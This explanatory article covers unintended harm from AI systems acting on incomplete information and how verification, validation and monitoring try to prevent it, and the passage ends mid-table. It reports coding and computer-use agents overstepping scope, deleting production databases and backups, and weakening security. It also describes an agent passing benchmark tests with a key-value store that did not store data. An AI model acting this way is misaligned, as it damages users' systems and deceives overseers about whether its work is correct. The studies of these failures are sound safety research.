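# Unintended harm from AI systems acting on incomplete information, and how verification, validation and monitoring are meant to prevent it

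## What incomplete information, verification and validation mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system acts on incomplete information when it lacks a fact it needs to choose the right action. The fact may concern the world around the system, the task, or the limits on what the system may do. A driverless car may meet an object unlike anything in the data it learned from, and a program that manages a company's servers may receive an order to delete "the old one" when there are several. Either can then do harm that nobody intended, even if every part works properly and nobody has attacked the system. Engineers guard against such harm in three main ways. Verification checks a system against a written statement of what it must do, validation checks that the system and the statement match what people want, and runtime monitoring observes the system while it works. Engineers developed these methods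 largely for machinery and hand-written software, and the methods fit less well where a system has learned its behaviour from data.

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, argue that every model of a complex real-world setting is incomplete, whether a person wrote it or a machine learned it. They define a negative side effect as an undesired effect that an action has in addition to its intended one. A system can cause such an effect even when its objective matches what its user wants and it performs its task optimally given the information it has.

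### Four ways to lack information

A system that learned from examples may meet a situation that the examples did not cover. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describe an image classifier that sorts objects into *n* categories. If an object belongs to none of them, the classifier must give a wrong answer unless its builders gave it a working "none of the above" option. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution. They use the term distribution shift when the situations a system meets in use differ from those it trained on.

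Information can also be missing in a familiar situation, because the sensors show only part of the state. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), which collects case studies from a workshop of specialists, describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. The vehicle perceives by sonar, has no satellite positioning and receives few updates, while ocean currents push it off course. Its designers may have foreseen all these conditions, but the vehicle still cannot measure its exact position when it has to steer.

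A system's information can be incomplete because its model of the world omits a feature that matters, and better sensors would not fix this. Saisubramanian and colleagues imagine a driverless car that its makers have tested for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules. The car still drives through puddles at speed and soaks people on the pavement. Its cameras may register both the puddle and the pedestrian, but its model does not represent splashing as bad. For a car that minimises travel time, driving fast through the puddle is therefore the best available action.

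Finally, the instruction may leave something out. This problem has grown with the spread of agents, AI systems that take actions through tools or machinery over several steps. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an instruction underspecified when it does not state which operation to perform, which object to perform it on, or how far the operation may reach. Their example of a reference that fits several candidates is "the old one". *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when the request and its available context together do not determine the sequence of actions. By this definition, an order to delete the old copy of a file is complete if the folder has one old copy, but incomplete if it has five.

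The four cases need different fixes. More training data may teach a classifier to recognize a new kind of object, but an agent can learn which of five old copies a user meant only from the user or some record of the user's wishes. The cases can also occur together, as when an agent with vague instructions works on a system it can only partly inspect.

### Verification, validation and runtime monitoring

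Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, a written statement, often in logic or mathematics, of what the system must and must not do. In *Product Validation*, part of NASA's systems engineering guidance, verification supplies objective evidence that a product meets every "shall" statement in its requirements, while validation shows that the product works as its customers and users expect in its intended environment. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, express verification as the question "Did I build the system right?" and validation as "Did I build the right system?"

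Definitions of these terms vary somewhat. Russell and his co-authors describe verification as proof that a system has certain formal properties. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) also counts tests and simulations, as does the glossary of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The glossary accepts qualitative justifications as well as guarantees, and warns that definitions in the field are not equivalent. NIST, the US standards institute, takes its definition of validation from an international quality standard: confirmation that a product fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. That wording makes less allowance for the requirements themselves being wrong.

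The formal version shows most clearly what a successful check establishes. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the traditional verification task as

E, M ⊨ P

where M is the system or an abstract description of it, P is the property that it should have, E is a description of its environment, and the symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". If M is the control software of a machine, E describes the surroundings that the machine senses and acts on. Russell and colleagues state the same pattern in words: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The conclusion is conditional, and it can let people down at either end. The assumptions φ may be false in the real world, or the system may satisfy ψ to the letter and behave in ways that people find highly undesirable. There is often a further distance to cover, because many systems are too complex to verify directly. As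 Leahy and colleagues explain, engineers then verify a simplified model of the system, and the result carries over only as far as the simplification preserved what matters.

A robot vacuum cleaner, an example that Russell and his co-authors take from a standard AI textbook, shows how a system can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the specification tells the robot to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its own dirt container. The robot cleans the floor, dumps the dirt back onto it and cleans it up again, over and over, adding to the total collected each time. This behaviour passes verification because no other behaviour collects more dirt, but it fails validation because the owner wants a clean floor. The specification should have referred to the cleanliness of the floor. No proof could have exposed this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of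 "desirable" against which to prove that a specification is the right one. NASA warns that systems in ordinary engineering can also pass verification and fail validation, which leads to extensive rework, and it advises frequent contact with users from the early phases of a project.

After these checks, a runtime monitor observes the system in operation to detect or block behaviour that breaks a rule or leaves known conditions. In a simulated warehouse that Farrell and colleagues describe, a monitor checks the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker against limits drawn from standards for robots that share a workspace with people. Other monitors check the system's surroundings. Makers of driverless cars define an operational design domain, the road, weather, place and time of day in which a vehicle is supposed to work, and a monitor can raise an alarm when the vehicle leaves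 it. A monitor may detect that a car no longer slows as quickly as it should, but Leahy and colleagues point out that the monitor alone cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier from then on, keep to less hazardous conditions or stop altogether.

### Three gaps between a check and the world

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) name the gaps that let a system pass its checks and still fail. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what the specification says. The model gap is the difference between the real environment and the description of it that the checkers used ("model" here means that description, not a language model). The evaluation gap arises when the system violates the specification in a situation that the assumed environment allows, but the check misses it.

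Their leading example is a key-value store, a simple database that keeps each value under a name and returns it on request. An AI agent had the task of making one faster. Its version handled about six times as much traffic and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the values. The benchmark generated its test values by a predictable rule, so the agent's version kept only the starting number and regenerated each value on demand. There was a requirement gap, because the specification never stated that the store must keep whatever a client puts in. There was also a model gap, because the test values were predictable, while real clients supply arbitrary ones. Fixing one gap would not fix the other, since an unpredictable workload would have exposed this trick but left the requirement missing from the specification.

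A proof closes the evaluation gap if the proof system and the software that checks the proof are correct. Tests only narrow it, because they cover only some situations. Validation addresses the requirement gap, which proofs and tests do not, by showing the system's behaviour to the people whose wishes count. It also narrows the model gap when it takes place under real conditions instead of in a simulator. Runtime monitoring can also help with the model gap. Krentsel and colleagues recommend monitoring important assumptions about the environment as well as the requirements, because a broken assumption can give warning before the system visibly misbehaves. But engineers who derive their monitors from the same documents as the tests may leave out the same unstated rules.

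A specification and a model can cover every case exactly if the system is small enough. An adder for 8-bit numbers, for example, has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and the correct output for each is the sum modulo 256. Even then, the result holds only for arithmetic, and timing or heat would need their own requirements and models. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that the requirement and model gaps are closed for open and changing systems.

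These gaps do not match the four ways of lacking information one to one. An order to delete "the old one" is a small example of a requirement gap. The puddle is another, because no requirement mentions splashing. Even if the car could predict the path of every drop, it would still soak people. An object of an unknown kind usually points to a model gap, since whoever tested the classifier assumed there were fewer kinds of object. Weak sensors need not cause a gap if the checkers allowed for them. Russell and colleagues note that it may be practical to verify that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, and so to avoid modelling the real environment. That is a weaker guarantee than correct action, but it may be the only one possible for an underwater vehicle that has lost its position.

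### Why learned systems are harder to check

In ordinary software, the specification comes first. People work out from a program's purpose how it should behave, either by fixing the output for each input or by setting the rules of computation, and a checker compares the program with that specification. Kroll and Berzins explain that machine learning reverses this order. Developers choose a data set and a training objective, and an automatic procedure induces the rules from the data, so any specification is implicit in those choices. A verifier can check a payroll program against a tax table, but a pedestrian detector is trained on many labelled photographs, and it is far from clear what a verifier should compare it with.

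Writing the missing specification by hand is difficult. The rule that a car must stop at least ten feet short of a pedestrian fits on one line, but Leahy and colleagues observe that checking it means following the car from sensor signals through a decision to braking, and each stage needs a different kind of description. The learned part is also hard to simplify in the way verifiers usually rely on. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) described a neural network with thousands of parameters as hard to model even with its training frozen, and networks are now far larger. If a system keeps learning in use, the verifier must either account for its future versions or repeat the check as it changes.

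A data set is also finite, while the physical world can usually produce an unlimited range of situations, and Kroll and Berzins conclude that performance in real use will fall below laboratory estimates. How much this matters depends on the task. A system that recognises the known staff of a building at its entrance works in a nearly closed world, because the list of right answers is fixed, whereas a system that must name any face works in an open one. Statistical theory offers some guarantees about learned behaviour, but Russell and colleagues found that these mostly assume independent examples from a single unchanging source, an assumption that distribution shift violates. They also found that even when the assumption holds, the guarantees require impractically large samples.

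Hand-written rules only partly avoid the problem. Kroll and Berzins find that systems built from explicit rules are easier to verify because their designers made explicit choices, but that those choices can hide assumptions about the world that validation then has to uncover. Data-driven systems tend to be harder to verify, but people can at least examine what the data measure and whom or what they leave out.

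### Four views on the remedy

People who work on these problems disagree about where to put the main effort. Advocates of proof want engineers to show mathematically, before anyone uses a system, that it cannot break its specification under stated assumptions. Advocates of testing would rather base trust on measured performance, in trials and then in operation, than on a description of the world that may be wrong. Others expect some errors to get past every prior check, so they focus on monitors and limits that contain a system while it runs. Still others think a system should ask or hold back when it is unsure. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) defends this view for agents, because a user can discard a chatbot's wrong answer but may be unable to recover a record that an agent has deleted.

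## How missing information turns into harm

An AI system usually acts even when it lacks a relevant fact. It ranks the possible actions using the information and objective it has, and it does harm when the missing fact would have changed the ranking. The fault may lie in the rule the system learned, in what its sensors can distinguish, or in which effects its model penalizes.

### Different rules that fit the same data

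Training selects a rule that gives the right answers on a set of examples, but many different rules usually do so. Suppose a system must learn how an output depends on an input x, and its examples are the inputs 1, 2 and 3 with the outputs 1, 2 and 3. The rule f(x) = x fits them perfectly. So does

g(x) = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

because the added product is zero at each of the three inputs. At x = 4, however, f gives 4 and g gives 10, and at x = 10 they give 10 and 514. Multiplying the product by any other number produces yet another rule with a perfect record, so the examples leave an infinite choice.

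The learning procedure has to make that choice in some other way, for example by favouring simple or smooth rules, and the rules it favours may not match the world. A car might learn to recognise closed lanes from recordings in which every closure had both a line of cones and a truck with a flashing arrow. "Leave the lane when cones cross it" and "leave the lane when an arrow truck stands in it" fit these recordings equally well. A car that has learned the arrow rule will drive into the first closure that has only cones, perhaps with full confidence.

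Testing the car on more recordings from the same roads would not expose the problem, because both rules would pass. The developers need recordings in which the cones and the truck appear separately. They can collect these if they suspect the two rules have become confused, but a real driving system learns from a great many features, and nobody can list every pair that happened to occur together.

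Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a similar problem with a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea, which mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and locked onto it. The problem emerged only after the product reached Asia. In homes where everyone sleeps in a bed, treating hair on the floor as dirt always gives the right result, so tests in those homes could not have revealed that the rule was dangerous.

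### Situations that look alike

Even the best possible rule can fail if two situations produce the same sensor readings but call for different actions. A rule that depends only on the current readings must treat both situations alike, and training will favour the action that has the higher average reward.

Suppose that a car often meets a certain view of the road. In 99% of cases the way is clear, and in the other 1% there is a danger that the sensors do not show. Proceeding gains 1 point in the common state and costs 50 in the rare one, while stopping scores 0. The average value of proceeding is

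0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = +0.49

so training favours proceeding. The trained car does as well as its readings allow, and it still causes harm about once in every hundred encounters. Now suppose that the designers set the penalty too low, and the true cost of the rare outcome is 200. The true average is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01

and the car should stop. The training score would not reveal the mistake, because it uses the designers' figure of 50 and stays positive. The right action changes when the cost passes 99.

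A wrong estimate of the frequency can have the same effect. If the loss really is 50 but the rare state makes up 2% of encounters in use, the average result of proceeding falls to 0.98 − 1.00 = −0.02, and stopping becomes slightly better. Small data sets make such errors likely. When the true frequency is 1%, a sample of 100 independent encounters will contain no rare case about 37% of the time, and proceeding will have succeeded in every example the system learned from.

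The same figures give the value of the missing fact. A car that could tell the two states apart would proceed only in the common one and would average 0.99 per encounter. With the harm at 50, that is 0.50 more than always proceeding. A better sensor, or a pause for a second look, is therefore worthwhile if it resolves the doubt at a loss of less than 0.50 per encounter.

A recall by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, may involve harm caused by missing information. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, something then temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision resulted. If the obstruction hid the officer from the car's sensors, the scene would have looked much like an intersection with no officer. But the car had observed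 the officer moments earlier, so it could have used its recent record to tell the two situations apart. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6.

### Harms that the model leaves out

A system can follow a sound rule and see its surroundings clearly yet still cause a negative side effect, as the car that soaks pedestrians does. If the car's travel time is T, it soaks N people, and each soaking is as bad as a delay of h, the public would want it to minimise T + hN. Leaving splashes out of the model amounts to setting h to zero, so a better route planner would only find more puddles where driving through at speed saves time.

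Negative side effects are hard to catch in testing because the system often still completes its task. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that people fairly easily identify side effects that stop the system from finishing, but typically struggle to identify those that don't at design time.

Their classification also covers how severe an effect is, how often it occurs, and whether an action causes it every time or only by chance. Some effects are reversible, though perhaps only with outside help, as when a person repaints a wall that a robot has marked. Others, such as a broken vase, are irreversible. Some effects are also unavoidable. If every road to the destination has puddles, the car can reduce splashing only by accepting more delay, and the right balance depends on how much people mind each.

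Designers leave such harms out because they cannot foresee every effect, they often sell one system for use in many settings, and individuals and cultures differ in which effects they mind. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe driverless cars in Boston that were programmed to avoid obstacles and stopped for seagulls standing in the street. Everyone wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but their programming did not include the fact that they could edge forward and startle the birds into moving. Developers later added it. Such a repair fixes one omission after it has caused trouble, so researchers have also looked for general methods of avoiding side effects that nobody has listed.

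### How often coding agents guess

An agent with a vague instruction can face all of these problems together. The instruction may fit several objects without specifying which one is meant, and the agent may give too little weight to the damage from choosing wrongly. Ji and colleagues built a benchmark, UnderSpecBench, to measure how often coding agents overstep when given such instructions. These agents are language models connected to tools that run commands, edit files and operate online services.

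The benchmark has 69 families of routine software operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches of a code repository, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Ji and colleagues based each family on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour. For the tasks that destroy data, they drew on the 2017 deletion of a production database at the code-hosting company GitLab. They wrote one fully explicit instruction per family and derived 31 variants by substituting phrases, for a total of 2,208 prompts.

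The variants differ in intent clarity, target certainty and blast radius. Intent clarity has four levels, from a plain statement of the action to wording that removes the context and hints at a live system. Target certainty also has four, from an object's unique full name to phrases that fit several objects. Blast radius has two levels, depending on whether the action concerns a contained part of the system or a shared or production part, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it. The files, tools and correct action stay the same, so any systematic difference in behaviour comes from the wording.

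Each agent worked in an isolated container with human confirmation switched off. A scoring program compared the system's state before and after the run, and checked the changes against a list of objects the agent should have changed and a list of those it should have left alone. A run was a safe success if the agent carried out the intended action and nothing more. It was an overstep if the agent acted on the wrong object, used a broader or more destructive operation than the task needed, or did both. If the agent took no action, a language model classified its final message as a question, a refusal or a deferral (the agent only analysed, planned or reported). A human annotator agreed with the model on 85 of 100 sampled cases.

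Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Depending on the combination, agents crossed a boundary in 55.8 to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, or 27.0 to 46.3% of all runs, including those in which they held back. Among runs in which agents acted, safe success fell from 67.9% when the target was uniquely named to 8.6% when it was most ambiguous, while actions on a wrong target rose from 9.6 to 75.1%. Vague intent had a smaller effect, lowering safe success from 50.9 to 29.4%.

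The fall to 8.6% is partly due to the test's design. When a phrase fits several objects and only one counts as correct, an agent that acts can succeed only by luck or by inferring the right one from context. How often the agents acted is more revealing. They acted in 70.9% of runs with the clearest target, and this fell only to 59.5% with the most ambiguous. The scale of possible damage made little difference, as they acted in 65.5% of runs on contained parts of a system and 64.0% on shared or production parts.

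Even when instructions uniquely named the target, agents exceeded the necessary scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted. The type of task also mattered. Agents exceeded the scope in 14.4 to 37.6% of all runs on tasks that change one bounded object, compared with 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure, where one setting can affect many services. Ji and colleagues present the infrastructure figure as a trend, not a precise estimate.

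Outright refusals were rare, at no more than 2.5% of runs for any combination of model and harness. How often agents asked a question depended on both. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs in the OpenCode harness and 44.5% in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in its maker's harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode. DeepSeek-v4 also acted most often, so it had both the most safe successes (36.8% of all runs) and the most oversteps (46.3%), and a score that counted only completed tasks would have favoured it.

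Agents asked clarifying questions more often as the target became more ambiguous, but the frequency did not rise steadily as the intent became vaguer or the stakes increased. Ji and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous target gives the agent a concrete question to ask, such as which of three branches to delete. The potential for widespread damage signals danger, but does not show the agent which fact is missing.

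Several of the tested models, including Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, were the smaller versions in their families. Companies also often require a person to approve risky actions, and their staff can supply context that the test withheld. So Ji and colleagues do not present their rates as a forecast of incidents in supervised use.

### Ordinary requests with harmful results

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a different sort of test to study stronger models. They tested computer-use agents, which operate a desktop computer and its applications much as a person would. They looked for unsafe actions that the user did not intend, even though the request was innocent and nobody had tampered with the computer. In one case, an agent was asked to set up an account with limited privileges for remote login. It enabled password login for the whole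 machine, which left the machine more exposed to attack.

Jones and colleagues excluded slips, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save", because they expected more capable agents to make fewer of them. They wanted cases where an agent misread the request and then worked deliberately towards a harmful result. When an agent wrote out its reasoning, they used that text to tell the two apart, though they acknowledged that it may not reflect the model's real reasoning.

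Their system, AutoElicit, starts with harmless tasks from OSWorld, an established benchmark for these agents. A language model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during the task and slightly rewords the instruction to make it more likely. Other models check that the new wording still resembles an ordinary request with a safe reading. The agent then carries out the request, and an automatic evaluator inspects what happened. If the evaluator finds no harm, the system rewords the instruction and tries again, up to ten times. Jones and colleagues prepared 361 starting points from 66 tasks, each consisting of a possible harm and an initial wording. With GPT-5 doing the rewording, the search found harm from most of those they tried:

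| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 86.7% |

These percentages measure how often a determined search for harm succeeded, so they are a poor guide to how often a single ordinary request goes wrong. For Haiku and Operator, Jones and colleagues kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. Between 69 and 86% of the successes also needed at least one rewording after the initial one. Most of the harms were moderate or minor. For Haiku, about a tenth of the starting points led to harm that the evaluator rated high or critical.

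Jones and colleagues tested Opus 4.5, the strongest agent in the table, on a random sample of 120 starting points and did not filter out tasks that were already risky. Its higher figures therefore do not show that capability makes agents more dangerous. They also tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the starting points that had led to the most severe harms in Haiku. After a preliminary check by people, the search's success rate was 80% on the operating-system cases and 70% on the others. In a fuller check of results from Haiku and Opus 4.5, human annotators upheld 79.5% of the harms the evaluator had flagged.

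Many of the wordings led more than one agent to cause harm. Jones and colleagues ran 117 confirmed examples three times on each of seven other agents. Depending on the agent, 35.0 to 53.8% of the examples led to harm at least once. Vague requests to clean up, for instance, led to sweeping deletions. Agents did not reliably preserve data or limit their changes when the instruction didn't ask them to. Stronger models have appeared since both studies, but even a more capable agent would have to infer a user's unstated wishes from context, ask about them, or choose an action it could undo.

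### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019), the US accident investigator, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

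The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not correctly identify her or predict where she was going. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never as a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It could therefore treat her as standing still or travelling along a lane, even though she had been moving steadily across the road.

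The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response because it worried about false alarms. This resembles the trade-off in the worked example, since the delay was meant to prevent frequent, minor harm from needless hard stops but risked rare, serious harm in a real emergency. Uber relied on the human operator to respond in such cases, but the operator was looking at a phone.

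The main disagreement is over responsibility. The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its weak supervision of operators, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing. The operator was the last person who could have prevented the crash, but the system's design did not allow for people crossing outside crosswalks, and that fault would have been present with any operator.

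### The PocketOS database deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses rely on. In a short account, Ji and colleagues write that the agent was reportedly using the coding tool Cursor for a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. It acted on the live system instead and destroyed the backups stored with the data, which disrupted the rental businesses.

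The missing information was that the user meant the work to stay within staging. Ji and colleagues attribute the deletion to an instruction that did not enforce this limit. That explanation is open to dispute, because an instruction can only state a limit, not enforce it. The agent could delete production data only because it had access to production, and one operation could remove the backups because they were not stored separately. A clearer request might have prevented this deletion. Separate access rights and separately stored backups would also have limited the damage from an agent that misread a clear request.

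### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026, both before and after the company tried to fix the problem. Waymo described the first incidents to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated July 2. In six events on April 11 and 19, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that included better awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between closure cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

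Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles and began installing new software on June 16. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave these zones more priority over other freeway hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff give more help. It began resuming freeway driving on June 25.

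The incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites documents from a later recall and counts eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes two events that the California Department of Motor Vehicles singled out. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

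On November 11 the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It found that the Burlingame incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

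Information about the lane closures was available to a system able to find and use it. Signs stood at the Phoenix ramps, cones marked the Bay Area lanes, and the Phoenix closures had been planned. Waymo wrote that in the spring incidents the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. A car that recognised the closure but gave it too low a priority had the information about the road but weighed it wrongly, as when designers enter a penalty of 50 for a harm that should have a penalty of 200.

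Either explanation could account for the problem's return. An update can handle the closures engineers have studied but fail on others with a different layout, or it can leave the priorities wrong in situations the engineers did not try. Waymo attributes the later closed-lane incidents to unusual circumstances. It was still working on a remedy when it announced the new recall on November 20, Claims Journal reports.

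Waymo and the department also disagree about how serious the pattern is. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said they caused no collisions or injuries. It also reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The department described "recurrent incursions" that put road workers at risk. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a fleet can have a low overall crash rate and still fail repeatedly in one uncommon situation. The lack of injuries so far is weak evidence that the failures are harmless, since the cars entered places where people and machinery were working.

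California will let the cars back onto its freeways only after Waymo provides evidence that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. In November NHTSA began examining whether an earlier software fix, from late 2025, had failed to stop Waymo cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

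## The view that behaviour should be proved before use

A proof can cover every input in a stated set, including inputs that no tester would think to try. For example, a computer stores a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers. If each number can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are 3^3072 possible images, a figure with 1,466 digits, and a person could hardly tell any two of them apart. Testers could run a classifier on only a tiny fraction of these images, but a verifier can sometimes prove that the classifier gives them all the same label, because it analyses the whole set at once.

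Supporters of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a system, value it most where harm is rare but serious. Tests can miss such harm by chance, and tests on public roads put people at risk. A proof covers every case in a defined set, including the rare ones, and engineers can complete it before anyone rides in a self-driving car. When a proof fails, the verifier often finds an input on which the system goes wrong, so developers know what to repair. The guarantee holds only for the stated inputs, property and environment, and researchers dispute whether anyone can specify these well enough for open settings.

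### The verification problem

A neural network verification problem consists of an input set X, a network f and an output property. The verifier tries to prove that f(x) has the property for every x in X. It may instead find a counterexample, an input in X whose output lacks the property, or run out of time without an answer. In a common version, local robustness, X contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount ε in each pixel value, and the property is that the correct label keeps the highest score.

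Many networks combine weighted sums with a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. A tiny network with one input is enough to show the difficulty:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from 0 to 1

The task is to prove that f(x) is never negative. The graph would settle it, since f rises from 0 to 0.5 and then stays level, but nobody can draw the graph of a network with thousands of inputs. Verifiers work with bounds instead. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network in place of single numbers. As x runs from 0 to 1, ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. Meanwhile x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies in [0, 0.5]. Subtracting the second range from the first gives

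f(x) in [0 − 0.5, 1 − 0] = [−0.5, 1]

and the proof fails, because this range includes negative numbers. No input actually produces −0.5. For that, the first term would have to be 0, which requires x = 0, while the second was 0.5, which requires x = 1. Interval arithmetic discards the fact that both terms depend on the same x.

The verifier can still finish the proof by splitting the problem at x = 0.5. On the left half, x − 0.5 is never positive, so the second term is 0 and f lies in [0, 0.5]. On the right half, the first term lies in [0.5, 1] and the second in [0, 0.5], so f lies in [0, 1]. Neither range includes a negative number, so f is never negative. In this procedure, called branch-and-bound, the verifier bounds each part, sets aside the parts it has proved and splits the rest again.

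Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. On this interval the first term is just x, and the straight line 0.5x never falls below ReLU(x − 0.5). Therefore

f(x) ≥ x − 0.5x = 0.5x ≥ 0

and the property follows in one step. The line x − 0.5 never rises above ReLU(x − 0.5), so f(x) ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, and the two lines together give the exact range. Intervals would never prove the upper limit of 0.5, however finely the verifier split the right half, because a piece of width w always gives an upper bound of 0.5 + w. The best current tools propagate lines like these and adjust their slopes to tighten the result. Others use zonotopes, many-sided shapes that record how several quantities vary together.

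In a deep network, the linear bounds get looser with each layer as errors build up, so the verifier still has to split the problem into cases. A ReLU whose input may be positive or negative creates two cases, so 300 of them could create 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90. Branch-and-bound succeeds when good bounds settle nearly all of these combinations in large groups. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that bounding methods "can make stupid mistakes" through severe over-approximation, but that they work well in practice. Because correct bounds always contain the true range, loose ones can stop a verifier from proving something true but cannot lead it to prove something false.

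### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied what became the field's best-known test case, ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its advice in a very large table, which researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to replace. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. It takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn or no turn. The system follows the advice with the lowest score. One property to be proved is that "no turn" never has the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

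Reluplex extended the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It treated the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allowed their values to violate the ReLU function, and corrected the violations one by one. It split a ReLU into two cases only when repeated corrections had failed. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and verifiers have to exploit the structure of particular networks.

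Verifying these networks has become much faster since then. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In this year's verification competition, three tools solved all 186 problems based on the same networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The winner took about two seconds on many of them. The property held in 139 problems, and the tools found a counterexample in the other 47. Each counterexample is a single piece of bad advice, which does not show that two aircraft would collide, because the system keeps issuing advice as they move.

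### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the next edition had 13. α,β-CROWN won both times. It propagates linear bounds on a graphics card and splits problems by branch-and-bound. A team at the University of Illinois leads its development.

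A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The organisers group related problems into benchmarks, scale the points on each so that the best tool receives 100, and add up the results. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems in total. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample, and scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400.

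Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems with no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, a coding agent. A simple baseline tool that uses only a standard counterexample search and one round of bounds solved 1,551, so nearly half of the problems no longer require the most advanced methods.

The total also depends heavily on small networks. Almost a third of the problems came from a single benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The results of α,β-CROWN on six benchmarks show the variety:

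| Task | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
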